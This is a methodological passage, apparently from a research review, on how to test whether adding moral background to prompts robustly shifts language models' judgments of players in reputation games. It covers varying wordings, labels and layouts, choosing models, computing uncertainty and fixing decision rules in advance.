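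Repeating the same prompt is still necessary, because an answer that changes after rewording might have changed anyway. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how verdicts changed both when a prompt was repeated and when it was altered. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each post three times as written and once in each of 11 altered versions. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the most common of the three original verdicts.

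| Model | Posts where three reruns disagreed | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a change in point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the effect of these edits as mostly noise, because the average flip rate of 7.5 per cent lies within the range of the rerun figures. But the two measures aren't comparable, since the rerun figure counts a post if any of three answers differs from the others, while the judgment on an altered post has only one chance to flip.

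Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts on a post, and gives the less common one with probability e. Three runs then disagree with probability 3e(1 − e), which is close to 3e when e is small, whereas a single new answer differs from the majority with a probability close to e. The rate of flips after surface edits should therefore be compared with about a third of the rerun figure for posts that almost always get the same verdict, and two thirds for posts whose verdicts split evenly. Two thirds of the rerun figure is 2.6, 4.1 and 6.5 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude and Qwen, which is still below each model's rate of flips after surface edits. Trivial edits therefore probably did change some of their verdicts, if not many. A tester can avoid this mismatch by comparing one rewording with one rerun.

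Reruns also help predict where wording will matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model's verdict on a post flipped more often after an alteration when its repeated verdicts on that post were less consistent. In the two-player game, models' judgments agree about good recipients but vary about bad ones, so d_BC and d_BD, the entries that moral background is most likely to change, are probably also the most sensitive to wording.

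### How to vary the wording

A test across wordings takes six steps:

1. List the content of the case and of the moral background as separate statements. For the moral-information prompt, these include the goal, the criteria, the warning against automatic approval and the conditional permission to sanction.
2. Write several versions of the case and, independently, several versions of the background. Change the sentence structure and layout as well as individual words.
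3. Vary the labels of the actions, the order of the answers, the output format and the position of the background (system or user prompt).
4. Have people check that the versions are equivalent before any model answers them.
5. Run every version of the case without the background and with each version of it, keeping everything else the same.
6. Calculate a separate shift for each combination.

In the second step, a paraphrase can easily change the prompt's meaning. The moral-information prompt permits players to withhold from bad co-players if the aim is to deter exploitation. "It may be all right to refuse players with a bad reputation in order to discourage exploitation" is a fair paraphrase. "Players are right to refuse those with a bad reputation" is not, because it drops the condition and replaces permission with praise. The wording of the case needs the same care. "Keeps the money" and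 "does not contribute" describe the same act, but "leaves the others to pay" adds an accusation.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, using five yes-or-no questions. Both judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict, and 94 passed every check. The faults in the others were minor, such as a change of tone or an awkwardly placed sentence. But an altered post can preserve the conflict and still change the judgment being requested. The first-person version replaced the forum's crude question about the narrator with "Am I at fault?", and someone can be at fault without deserving the insult. Reviewers should therefore also look for changes in the question, in the strength of a rule and in any hint of blame.

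A model that writes the paraphrases shouldn't also be one of the judges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to alter the posts and left it out of the test, since models may respond differently to text in their own style.

The procedure need not cost more than repetition does. A tester could write five versions of the case and five of one background, then ask for each entry:

- 15 times for each version of the case without the background, which makes 75 answers;
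- 3 times for each of the 25 combinations of case and background, which makes another 75.

This test would collect 150 answers per entry, or 1,800 for the twelve entries of the three-player game. Wei and colleagues collected the same number from each model by asking for every entry 50 times under each of three prompts. They covered two kinds of background in one wording each, whereas this test would cover one kind in five wordings.

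The tester can spread the labels, answer orders, formats and positions evenly over the versions of the case, provided that each version has the same settings with and without the background. Crossing every one of these settings with all 25 combinations would multiply the number of prompts.

### Labels and answers

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) showed how much labels can matter. The study repeated an earlier experiment in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The original prompt called the two options "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg used eight layouts with these labels and the same eight with "(A)" and "(B)". The layouts differed in details such as the order of the options, the marks between sections and whether the final instruction was a question.

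Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent of the four models compared in this way, but it still changed 19.8 per cent of its choices when only the labels changed. It made the same choice under all 16 prompts in 12.6 per cent of scenarios, while Llama 3 8B did so in 1.3 per cent.

Oh and Demberg ran the models at a temperature of 0.6 and did not rerun the original prompt for comparison, so chance accounts for some of the changes. The share of scenarios in which a model makes the same choice under every prompt also falls as a tester adds prompts. On average, a new prompt changed 21 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's choices. If those changes had been independent, the choice would have stayed the same across all 15 comparisons in only about 2 per cent of scenarios. The actual share is higher because the changes cluster in the same scenarios. The average rate of change is therefore easier to compare between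 studies than the share of scenarios with no change.

Label effects can also look like moral preferences. In the original experiment, the option that spared the larger group appeared as "Case 1" three times as often as it appeared as "Case 2". A model that always picked "Case 1" would have appeared to favor saving more lives. To remove this bias, Oh and Demberg counterbalanced the labels, giving each feature an equal chance of appearing under either one.

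The labels in the three-player prompt also need to be varied. In the published example, X is always the contribution and Y is always the refusal. If a model is more likely to approve of anything called X, or of whichever action comes first, its answers will look more like image scoring than they should. A tester can make X the refusal in half of the prompts.

The question also needs balancing, because "yes" is always the approving answer to "Is this action acceptable?" Suppose a model would approve of half of all refusals, but a leaning towards "no" changes 15 of every 100 answers from yes to no. Its measured approval is then 0.35. If the tester instead asks "Is this action unacceptable?", the same leaning produces 35 answers of "yes" and 65 of "no". Since "no" is now the approving answer, measured approval is 0.65. Averaging the results from the two questions gives the correct 0.50. The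 leaning would also cancel out of the shift if it had the same effect with and without the background, but it can change fewer answers when approval is near 0 or 1.

A test needs some cases with an obvious answer, to check that the model can follow the format. When Oh and Demberg had models choose between killing people and sparing them, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99 per cent of the time with the original labels and 94 per cent with "(A)" and "(B)". With the same change, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 90 to 51 per cent, no better than guessing. In a reputation game, the entries for good recipients can serve as these cases. If a paraphrase makes a model condemn people who help good recipients, the tester should suspect the format before drawing conclusions about the model's moral judgments.

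### Format and position

Where the background appears in the prompt may matter as much as how it is worded. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 100 unaltered posts and moved the instructions from the user prompt to the system prompt without rewording them. GPT-4.1 changed 39 per cent of its verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11 per cent. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 21 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 13 per cent of Claude's.

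They conclude that such choices affect verdicts more than any change to the story. The comparison is not quite fair, because these 100 posts contained equal numbers from four categories of verdict. In the full collection, more than half the posts belong to the category whose verdicts change least, in which only the other person is at fault. A sample with fewer of these posts will show more flips whatever the tester changes. Still, 39 per cent is ten times the share of posts on which GPT-4.1's three reruns disagreed.

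Wei and colleagues put the moral background in the system prompt, while Pires and colleagues put it in the user prompt. This difference could be part of the reason a goal of promoting cooperation had opposite effects in the two main experiments. Testing each background in both the system prompt and the user prompt would help check this.

Models' verdicts seem to depend on the format of the task even when the models reason before answering. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found that 19.4 per cent of the models' verdicts changed with the format. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are newer, but they may have the same problem.

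The effect of layout also varies greatly between models. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a second paper based on much the same experiment as the first, compares three ways of changing the prompt in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each change produced.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
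|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the player's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game: neutral, moral or in terms of risk | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The second row is the closest to moral background, since one of its three framings puts the game in moral terms. For GPT-5.2, the layout of the player's description mattered about four times as much as the framing. A tester who compared a neutral prompt in prose with a moral one in bullet points could easily mistake an effect of the layout for an effect of the moral content. This mistake is easy to make with the leading-eight prompt, because it adds a short list of named properties to the basic prompt. Control text should therefore have the same layout as the background it replaces.

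Effects of this size are less likely in a test of judgment, because a model that judges one case at a time has no partner whose reactions could amplify the effect. In a repeated game, each move influences the next, so a small initial difference can grow. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies, changing from prose to bullets moved its cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 when it played against a copy of itself.

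### Comparing shifts as well as levels

The wording of a prompt can change how much a model approves of an action without changing the effect of the moral background. In this invented example, two models judge a good player who refuses to help two bad co-players, and the prompts describe the refusal in three ways.

| Wording | Model 1 without background | Model 1 with background | Shift | Model 2 without background | Model 2 with background | Shift |
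|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "does not contribute" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "keeps the money" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| "pays nothing in" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Model 1's approval of sanctions depends heavily on the wording, so no single level should be reported as its general approval. The moral background still shifts that approval by 0.30 under every wording. Model 2's baseline is the same under every wording, and its average shift is also 0.30, but the effect almost disappears under the third wording. Checking only the baselines would therefore wrongly suggest that the effect is more reliable in Model 2.

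The example also shows why the wording must stay the same within each comparison. If a tester measured Model 1 with "keeps the money" and no background, then with "pays nothing in" and background, the apparent shift would be only 0.05. The moral-information prompt has a mild form of this problem, because Wei and colleagues rewrote the opening of the system prompt when they added the goal.

Real shifts won't be as regular as Model 1's, partly because a baseline near 0 or 1 leaves less room for them. The tester should report each shift with its baseline and its plus or minus sign. If the background raises approval by 0.30 under one wording and lowers it by 0.30 under another, the average size of the change is 0.30, but the background has no consistent effect.

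It helps to decide what will count as success before seeing the answers. With 25 combinations of case and background, a tester might require an average shift of at least 0.20 and a rise in at least 22 combinations. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them in advance, because a tester can always find a few shifts among the 25 that look impressive.

### The checks in the two experiments

Wei and colleagues ran one such check. They replaced the labels X and Y with "cooperate" and "defect" and got similar results, which is useful evidence that the loaded words alone did not cause the pattern. But both versions of the prompt described contributing as a personal burden. A model could respond to that description and ignore the labels, and then the results would be similar even if the model were very sensitive to moral language.

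A better check would pair each label with each description. The neutral description could state only that a player pays one unit into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. If approval of withholding rises under this description, the earlier tendency towards image scoring was partly due to the wording. If the shift also stays the same, the claim about moral background still holds, but the claim about the baseline does not.

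One alternative wording is also a small sample. Suppose an effect disappears under a third of all reasonable wordings. A tester who tries one alternative will miss this two times out of three. With ten alternatives, the chance of missing it is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Testing a single alternative can therefore reveal that a result is fragile, but if the effect persists, that is only weak evidence that the result is robust.

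Pires and colleagues varied the case much more. They used all four instructions with every case, so their design allows a stronger analysis than the averages they report. The five templates and nine topics form 45 combinations, each with 240 pairs of names. Within each combination, a tester could compare the same 240 cases with and without an instruction to see whether the shift holds across templates and topics or comes from a few of them.

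None of this varies the instructions, each of which has a single wording. When the universalisation sentence led Llama 3.1 8B to call nearly every donor bad, for example, the model could have been reacting to the idea of everyone judging alike or to something odd in the sentence's wording. The closely related Llama 3 8B was highly sensitive to layout in the self-driving car experiment, so the second explanation is worth testing. Trying five paraphrases of the sentence would probably show which explanation is right.

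### When a change of verdict is appropriate

Robustness to wording is only worth having in a model that also responds when the content changes, as when a tester reverses a rule. A model that gave the same verdict whatever the prompt contained would pass every test of wording, but it would be a poor judge, because relevant facts about the case should change a verdict, and so should moral background that supplies a good reason.

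Ye and colleagues propose that researchers state their claim first and then classify each planned change as relevant or irrelevant to it. The claim should still hold after an irrelevant change, such as a new layout. If a relevant change alters the result, it shows where the claim applies. Classifying changes in advance prevents researchers from dismissing inconvenient ones as "context" afterwards.

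People's names are irrelevant to how a model should judge donors in a reputation game. Pires and colleagues found that nearly all of their models judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and apparent cultural background of the people in the case. This is a fault even if the effect is small, because two people with identical records could end up with different reputations. It would also be a fault if moral background made a model more likely to excuse refusals by people with certain names.

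Topics had a larger effect, and it is harder to say whether that is a fault. Refusing money to someone who needs to eat does more harm than refusing an unspecified request for help, so a reasonable judge could be stricter about it, as the models were on average. Pires and colleagues accept that the variation may reflect sensitivity to context, but warn that it also makes judgments unpredictable. A tester could find out more by stating the recipient's need and the donor's cost in the prompt. If approval of refusals falls as the need grows, the model is responding to something relevant. If approval differs between "food" and "money" when the stated need and cost are the same, the choice of word is probably causing the difference.

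The altered Reddit posts include examples of both kinds. In some versions, the narrator admitted to reacting the same way before, which is evidence of a pattern and could justify more blame. In others, the narrator added, "I don't think I did anything wrong here." That adds no fact about the quarrel, but it made the models 1.9 percentage points more likely to blame the narrator alone. Changes in point of view fall in between. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story in the third person can subtly change how deliberate an act seems, so not every changed verdict in that group is a mistake.

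Sensitivity to irrelevant details can also have more than one explanation. Oh and Demberg conclude from the changing choices that large models can follow the task but fail at moral reasoning. That is reasonable for a model that picks the second option regardless of its content. But a judge who found two outcomes equally bad might also choose between them based on layout, and would still choose firmly in clear cases, as Llama 3.1 70B did. Under either explanation, any one of the changing choices cannot be treated as a settled moral preference.

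Ye and colleagues sort results into four classes: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, and inconclusive. A shift in judgment that appears only when the prompt states the costs of helping would be limited in scope, but could still be a useful finding. A shift that appears with bullet points but not in prose would be sensitive to implementation, and a user could rely on it only by keeping the exact prompt. Until someone tests reworded backgrounds, the shifts measured by Wei and colleagues and by Pires and colleagues are inconclusive on whether they depend on wording.

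## Testing the effect across models and computing its uncertainty

A shift that holds under many wordings in one model can be absent from another. The universalisation sentence that Pires and colleagues tried lowered approval of helping a good recipient (d_GC) by 0.829 in Llama 3.1 8B but not at all in the other three models. The average of the four shifts is −0.207 (the paper prints −0.217). Someone who saw only this average might wrongly expect a typical model to stop approving of about one helper in five. A tester should therefore report each model's shift alongside any average.

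The average is also a poor predictor of a fifth model's shift. Its standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the one an unlimited sample of models would give, is also 0.207. Whenever only one model moves, the standard error calculated from the spread between models equals the size of the average shift, however far that model moved, so the average is only one standard error from zero. These results show that the sentence can badly distort one model's judgments, but not that it lowers d_GC in models generally.

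### Choosing the models

Which models to test depends on the claim. A company that wants to steer one model in one product needs to test only that model. A claim about language models in general requires tests on models from several developers, including small and large models and at least two generations.

Testing one model from each developer is a good start, but if two models respond differently, the cause could be the developer, the size or the generation. For example, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models from eight companies, including Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024 and a version of DeepSeek V3 from a year later. A tester can separate these causes by adding pairs from the same developer, such as a small and a large model released together, or an old and a new model of similar size.

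Judgments can differ between model versions released only a few months apart. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, had models play a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a growing pot or pass. In the version that ends with an equal split, GPT-5.1 always passed. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the money from the third decision onwards.

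GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Wei and colleagues tested in late 2025, seem to be the newest models with published judgments of players in a reputation game. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. Researchers have tested some of them on other moral or strategic tasks, but those results can't show how the models would judge a refusal in a mixed group. A new test should include current models and at least one from an earlier experiment, to help tell whether a difference in results is due to the change of models.

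The tester should record each model's full identifier, the date of each run, the service that supplied the answers, the temperature and the reasoning setting. For a model run on their own computers, they should also record the numerical precision, because compressing a model can change its answers. The full identifier is needed because a short name like "Llama 2 13B" can refer to either a base or a chat version. Pires and colleagues list the base versions of Llama 2 in their table of models but the chat versions, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, in their table of results. The long explanations from Llama 2 13B suggest that Pires and colleagues used the chat versions. The difference matters for Llama 2 7B because it approved of nearly everything, which would be less surprising in a base model trained only to continue text.

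The effect of reasoning settings should be tested separately. DeepSeek trained V3 and its reasoning model R1 from the same base, yet V3 approved of 30 per cent of refusals to help a bad recipient and R1 approved of 68 per cent. The two models differ in more than whether they reason before answering, so it is cleaner to compare one model with reasoning on and off. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, measuring three shifts in each. Five of the six shifts changed by less than 0.02, but one of Qwen's fell by about a third, from 0.175 to 0.116. Two models are too few to conclude that the setting rarely matters. Excluding models that always reason also narrows the sample. Saponara and colleagues could use only models that let them turn reasoning off and see the probabilities of the possible answers.

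### Why related models count for less

Models from one developer often share training data, methods and goals, so a second model from the same family adds less evidence than one from elsewhere. Suppose a sample has k models from each developer, and the shifts of any two models from the same developer have a correlation of ρ. For estimating the average shift, M models are then worth about

M / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

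independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, eight models from four developers are worth 5.3, and eight from a single developer are worth 1.8.

The true correlation could be much lower. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have very different baselines in the two-player game, as do the Llama models. Sauter and Schirmer tested three models built on the same Mistral 7B base and compared their shifts with those of people. When the added text described someone's suffering, the correlation with the human shifts was 0.61 for one model, 0.22 for another and almost zero for the third. Chance could explain much of this gap, since the comparison used only 20 dilemmas, but we would also expect such a gap if later training matters more than a shared base.

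Since nobody has measured ρ for reputation games, the cautious choice is to average the results from each developer's models and treat each developer as one data point. The same applies to models that different companies have built on the same base model.

### How far effects vary between models

Sauter and Schirmer offer the widest comparison, with 22 models from six groups. They took moral dilemmas in which one option breaks a rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and added one of three kinds of context. The consequentialist version stated the benefits of breaking the rule, the emotional version described the victims' suffering, and the relational version made the victims the reader's own family. These additions partly change the dilemma, so they are not strictly moral background. The shift here is the change in the probability that a model chooses to break the rule. Each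 model answered each version 60 times, with three forms of the question and two orders of the options.

Nearly all the shifts were towards breaking the rule, and most were between 0.05 and 0.15. The consequentialist context shifted GPT-5.1 by 0.053 but Qwen3-8B by 0.175. The table gives the average shift for each group of models on the 108 dilemmas that had all three versions.

| Group | Models | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
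|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4 | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 4 | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Mistral and derived models | 4 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.045 |

All eighteen averages are positive. If each group counts as one data point, the average consequentialist shift is 0.103 with a standard error of 0.009, so the direction of this effect doesn't depend on counting related models separately.

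The conclusions about model size are weaker. Sauter and Schirmer report that sensitivity grows with the number of parameters, and the relational shift rises from 0.031 in models below 10 billion parameters to 0.107 in those above 100 billion. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so the largest class contains only DeepSeek V3 and V3.1. The larger shift could therefore come from how DeepSeek trained these models rather than from their size.

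The models differed more in the dictator game. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand and ran each one ten times. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split under all ten, and also when the amount or the unit changed. Gemini and Grok were erratic, and Mixtral somewhat so. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Testing only Claude or only Gemini would therefore have given a misleading estimate of how much wording affects models in general.

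The differences in that experiment are harder to interpret because each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so a model that misread its answers could look erratic. A tester should use one parser for all models. The paper also describes the system-prompt results mostly in words, and its descriptions conflict. It lists Llama among the models that became more generous under the system prompts of DeepSeek's and Grok's products, then names Llama as a model whose splits did not change significantly. A table with one row per model would have shown whether Llama's splits changed.

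In the game with the growing pot, Saponara and colleagues found that the choice of model affected play more than whether the prompt asked the model to choose as a participant or to predict what a participant would choose. The finding comes from comparing plotted curves, not from calculating how much of the variation each factor explains, and it applies to play without an added description of the player. It didn't hold on a questionnaire about social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's earnings, where the same change of prompt moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial answers.

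They then gave the models real participants' questionnaire answers and told the models to act accordingly, which is closer to adding moral background. More prosocial answers generally made the models less likely to take the money. The models' play also moved closer to people's. The error fell by an average of 25 per cent in one version of the game and 36 per cent in the other, but the standard deviations were 16 and 21 percentage points.

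GPT-5.4 Mini produced one of the two closest matches to human play, but it was also one of three models that passed a comprehension test on the rules less than 23 per cent of the time. A model can therefore produce the expected result without understanding the task. In a reputation game, a tester can check understanding by asking the model which co-players have a good reputation and what each of them would lose if the player withheld. The tester can then separately report results for models that fail.

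### The variance of an average shift

An observed shift has several sources of variation. Some models respond more strongly than others, some wordings have more effect than others, a particular wording may suit a particular model, and answers can change when a tester repeats the same prompt. If M models each answer W wordings n times with the background and n times without it, and these sources are independent, their variances add up. The variance of the average shift is

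σ²_model / M + σ²_wording / W + σ²_interaction / (M × W) + σ²_run / (M × W × n).

The interaction is the part of a shift specific to one combination of model and wording. The run variance is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of approval with and without the moral background. It is largest, at 0.5, when both probabilities are one half. The standard error is the square root of the sum of all the variance terms.

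Repeating prompts shrinks only the last term. In this invented example, shifts have a standard deviation of 0.20 between models and 0.15 between wordings, with no interaction, and approval is near 0.5. Each design uses 100 answers per condition for one entry.

| Models × wordings × runs | Model term | Wording term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 × 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0225 | 0.0050 | 0.22 |
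| 5 × 4 × 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 | 0.14 |
| 5 × 20 × 1 | 0.0080 | 0.0011 | 0.0050 | 0.12 |
| 10 × 10 × 1 | 0.0040 | 0.0023 | 0.0050 | 0.11 |

The design in the first row has the same layout as Wei and colleagues' experiment. With the same number of answers, an average shift of 0.30 would be 1.4 standard errors from zero in that design and 2.2 in the next one. Raising the number of runs in the first design from 50 to 5,000 would lower its standard error only from 0.22 to 0.21.

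For a fixed number of answers, one run per combination always gives the smallest standard error. But a single run can't separate the interaction from ordinary variation between runs or show whether a model's answers contradict each other. Two or three runs per combination are a reasonable compromise.

The 0.20 is invented but plausible. For the two entries about bad recipients, the shifts measured by Pires and colleagues have standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.29 across their four models, depending on the instruction. The dilemmas with added context gave much smaller values, between 0.03 and 0.06 within the open models and within the closed models. One reason may be that the added context names a definite benefit or victim, while a sentence such as the one on universalisation leaves the implications open. A tester should run a small pilot and put its standard deviations into the formula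 before fixing the design.

When five versions of the case are combined with five versions of the background, the wording term should be split into two, one for the case and one for the background, each divided by five. Using a single term with W = 25 would treat the 25 prompts as independent wordings, which they are not, because each version appears in five of them.

### Models and wordings as random factors

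The model term belongs in the formula only if the claim covers models beyond those tested. The tested models are then a random factor, and the differences between them add to the uncertainty. A tester who claims only that a background works in five named models can treat them as a fixed factor and drop the term, which lowers the standard error of the 5 × 4 × 5 design from 0.14 to 0.10.

In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, Herbert Clark (1973) criticised psychology experiments that tested people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about the whole language, using statistics that allowed for differences between people but not between words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, showed that ignoring differences between materials can produce many false positives. They recommended mixed models, which treat both people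 and materials as samples. In a reputation game, language models correspond to the people and wordings to the words.

The signalling instruction lowered approval of refusing a bad recipient by 0.402, 0.162, 0.013 and 0.053 in the four models, or 0.158 on average. If we treat all 43,200 answers per condition as independent, the standard error is at most 0.0034, and the average is at least 46 standard errors from zero. If we instead treat each model as one observation, the standard error is 0.087, and the average is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence about other models. The second standard error still leaves out the wording term, because the instruction had only one wording.

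A suitable mixed model for one entry is

log-odds of approval = β₀ + β₁B + (a_m + s_m B) + (b_w + t_w B),

where B is 1 with the moral background and 0 without it. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of disapproval. β₀ is the average baseline and β₁ the average shift. Language model m has its own baseline, a_m, and its own departure from the average shift, s_m. The terms b_w and t_w do the same for wording w. If there are several runs per combination, the tester can add terms for the interaction.

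The terms s_m and t_w are essential. Sauter and Schirmer used a mixed model for a survey of 132 people, but it let only the baseline vary by person and dilemma and assumed that the added context had the same effect across all of them. That assumption can make a model overstate how well a shift would carry over to new dilemmas. Their simpler analysis, which used the 20 dilemmas as data points, gave wider intervals but still found shifts above zero, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption.

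Four or five models are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and software often returns an implausible zero. A simple alternative is to average each model's shift over the wordings and calculate a 95 per cent interval from these averages. The interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side with two models, 3.2 with four and 2.4 with eight, so results from two models reveal almost nothing about other models. Because all the models share the same wordings, the spread between them doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of wordings, which the tester has to add separately.

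No calculation makes the models a random sample, because nobody draws them from a complete list and next year's models may be trained differently. The change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 is a good reason to date every claim and repeat the test on new releases.

### Entries near 0 or 1

The same influence shifts an entry less when the entry is already close to 0 or 1. If a background lowers the log-odds of approval by 2, an entry of 0.50 falls to 0.12, one of 0.95 falls to 0.72 and one of 0.998 falls only to 0.985. Three models could therefore show shifts of −0.38, −0.23 and −0.01 even though the background had the same effect on their log-odds.

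Sauter and Schirmer found that the size of a model's shift hardly depended on its baseline, but they averaged over many dilemmas, and the averages were well away from 0 and 1. Baselines in reputation games are often at 0 or 1, as with helping a good recipient in the two-player game.

A tester should choose the scale in advance. The difference in approval is better for practical questions because it shows how many verdicts change. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly a background affects different models, but they are infinite when approval is exactly 0 or 1, and estimates are unstable near those values. Even zero approvals in 50 independent answers are compatible with a true approval rate of almost 6 per cent. The most informative entries have baseline approval between about 0.1 and 0.9. If there are none, less clear-cut cases can help, such as a refusal that leaves the recipient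 only slightly worse off.

### Many entries, and claims of no shift

The three-player game has twelve entries. If a background had no effect and the tests were independent, testing each entry at the 5 per cent level would give at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. Testing the entries separately in five models would take 60 tests and give three false positives on average.

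The best protection against false positives is to name one or two main entries before the test and treat the rest as exploratory. If several entries matter equally, the tester can use Holm's method, which compares the smallest of the twelve p-values with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This limits the chance of any false positive to at most 5 per cent, even when the entries are related.

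A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the background has no effect. To show that any effect is negligible, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a range of shifts that would be too small to matter, such as −0.10 to 0.10. The effect counts as negligible only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the shift lies inside that range. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one against each limit.

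Suppose the 5 × 4 × 5 design gives an average shift of 0.02. Its 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.24, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a large one. With the invented standard deviations, bringing the interval inside the margin would take at least 17 models, even with unlimited wordings and runs. Claiming no shift in one named model is often more realistic.

Large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, so the average shift could pass an equivalence test even though every model changed. A claim that models in general don't respond therefore also requires each model's shift to be small.

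### A decision rule fixed in advance

Researchers should write down and date the criteria for success before collecting any answers, and the criteria now have to cover models and controls as well as wordings. These criteria are for a test with eight models from eight developers, ten wordings and two runs of each combination. The main entry is a good player's refusal in a mixed group, where the background is predicted to raise approval.

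1. Size: the average shift is at least 0.20, and its 95 per cent interval, with models and wordings as random factors, lies above zero.
2. Models: approval rises in at least seven of the eight.
3. Wordings: averaged over the models, approval rises under at least nine of the ten.
4. Controls: the shift is at least 0.15 larger than the shift from neutral text of the same length. For the claim that the models reason from a goal, a shift of at least 0.10 must also remain when the prompt contains the goal but no permission to refuse.

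The rule's thresholds are a matter of judgment, but a tester can work out their consequences. If each model were equally likely to move up or down, seven or more of the eight would rise in 3.5 per cent of tests. The second condition is also hard to meet when the effect is real. If shifts follow a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 0.20, about one model in six moves the other way. With the invented standard deviations, this design has a standard error of about 0.10. A true average shift of 0.20 would then fail the first condition at least half the time, while one of 0.30 would pass it in roughly 70 to 85 per cent of tests. By running the rule on simulated answers first, the tester could estimate how often a real effect passes all the conditions.

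Covering all twelve entries with and without one background takes a modest 3,840 answers, close to the 3,600 that Wei and colleagues collected from two models. Each control adds 1,920 answers, or 160 if the tester applies it only to the main entry.

The rule should also cover what to conclude when a condition fails. If the shift is large in some models and absent in others, the tester can claim an effect only for the models that show it. The tester should then confirm the effect with new wordings, because choosing the models with the largest shifts exaggerates it. If neutral text produces nearly the same shift, the moral content is not responsible, even if the shift is consistent. If the average shift is small, the tester can claim "no shift" only if the result passes the equivalence test. A result that passes neither the equivalence test nor the test for a shift is inconclusive.

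## Deciding whether the changed judgments would support cooperation

A shift in judgments can pass every test described so far and still leave people worse off. In the two-player experiment, the motivation instruction, which sets the goal of maximising cooperation, lowered approval of justified defection in all four models. This agreement makes the effect more credible, but to judge whether the effect is desirable, a tester has to work out how people would behave if the model's verdicts decided their reputations.

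### Putting a measured rule into a population

Pires and colleagues did this for the baseline rules of their 21 models. Their simulated population works as follows:

1. Each of 100 players has one of three action rules: always help, never help, or help only recipients with a good reputation. Players with the third rule are *discriminators*.
2. Players meet at random in the donation game, where the benefit is five times the cost. One intended act of help in a hundred fails.
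3. Observers update the donor's reputation using the language model's four entries as probabilities. They also record the wrong reputation 1 per cent of the time.
4. Once reputations have settled, a player compares payoffs with another player and may copy that player's action rule. The chance of copying is 50 per cent if the two earn the same and 73 per cent if the other earns 1 more. Occasionally a player switches to a random rule instead.
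5. The *cooperation index* is the share of interactions in which the donor helps, averaged over all 5,151 possible mixes of the three action rules and weighted by how often the population is in each mix.

When everyone agrees on reputations, the index is about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning. Most of the 21 models lie near the edge between image scoring and simple standing, so their judgments would support helping in roughly 50 to 75 per cent of interactions. Only Llama 3.3 70B, the one model close to stern judging, would come near the maximum.

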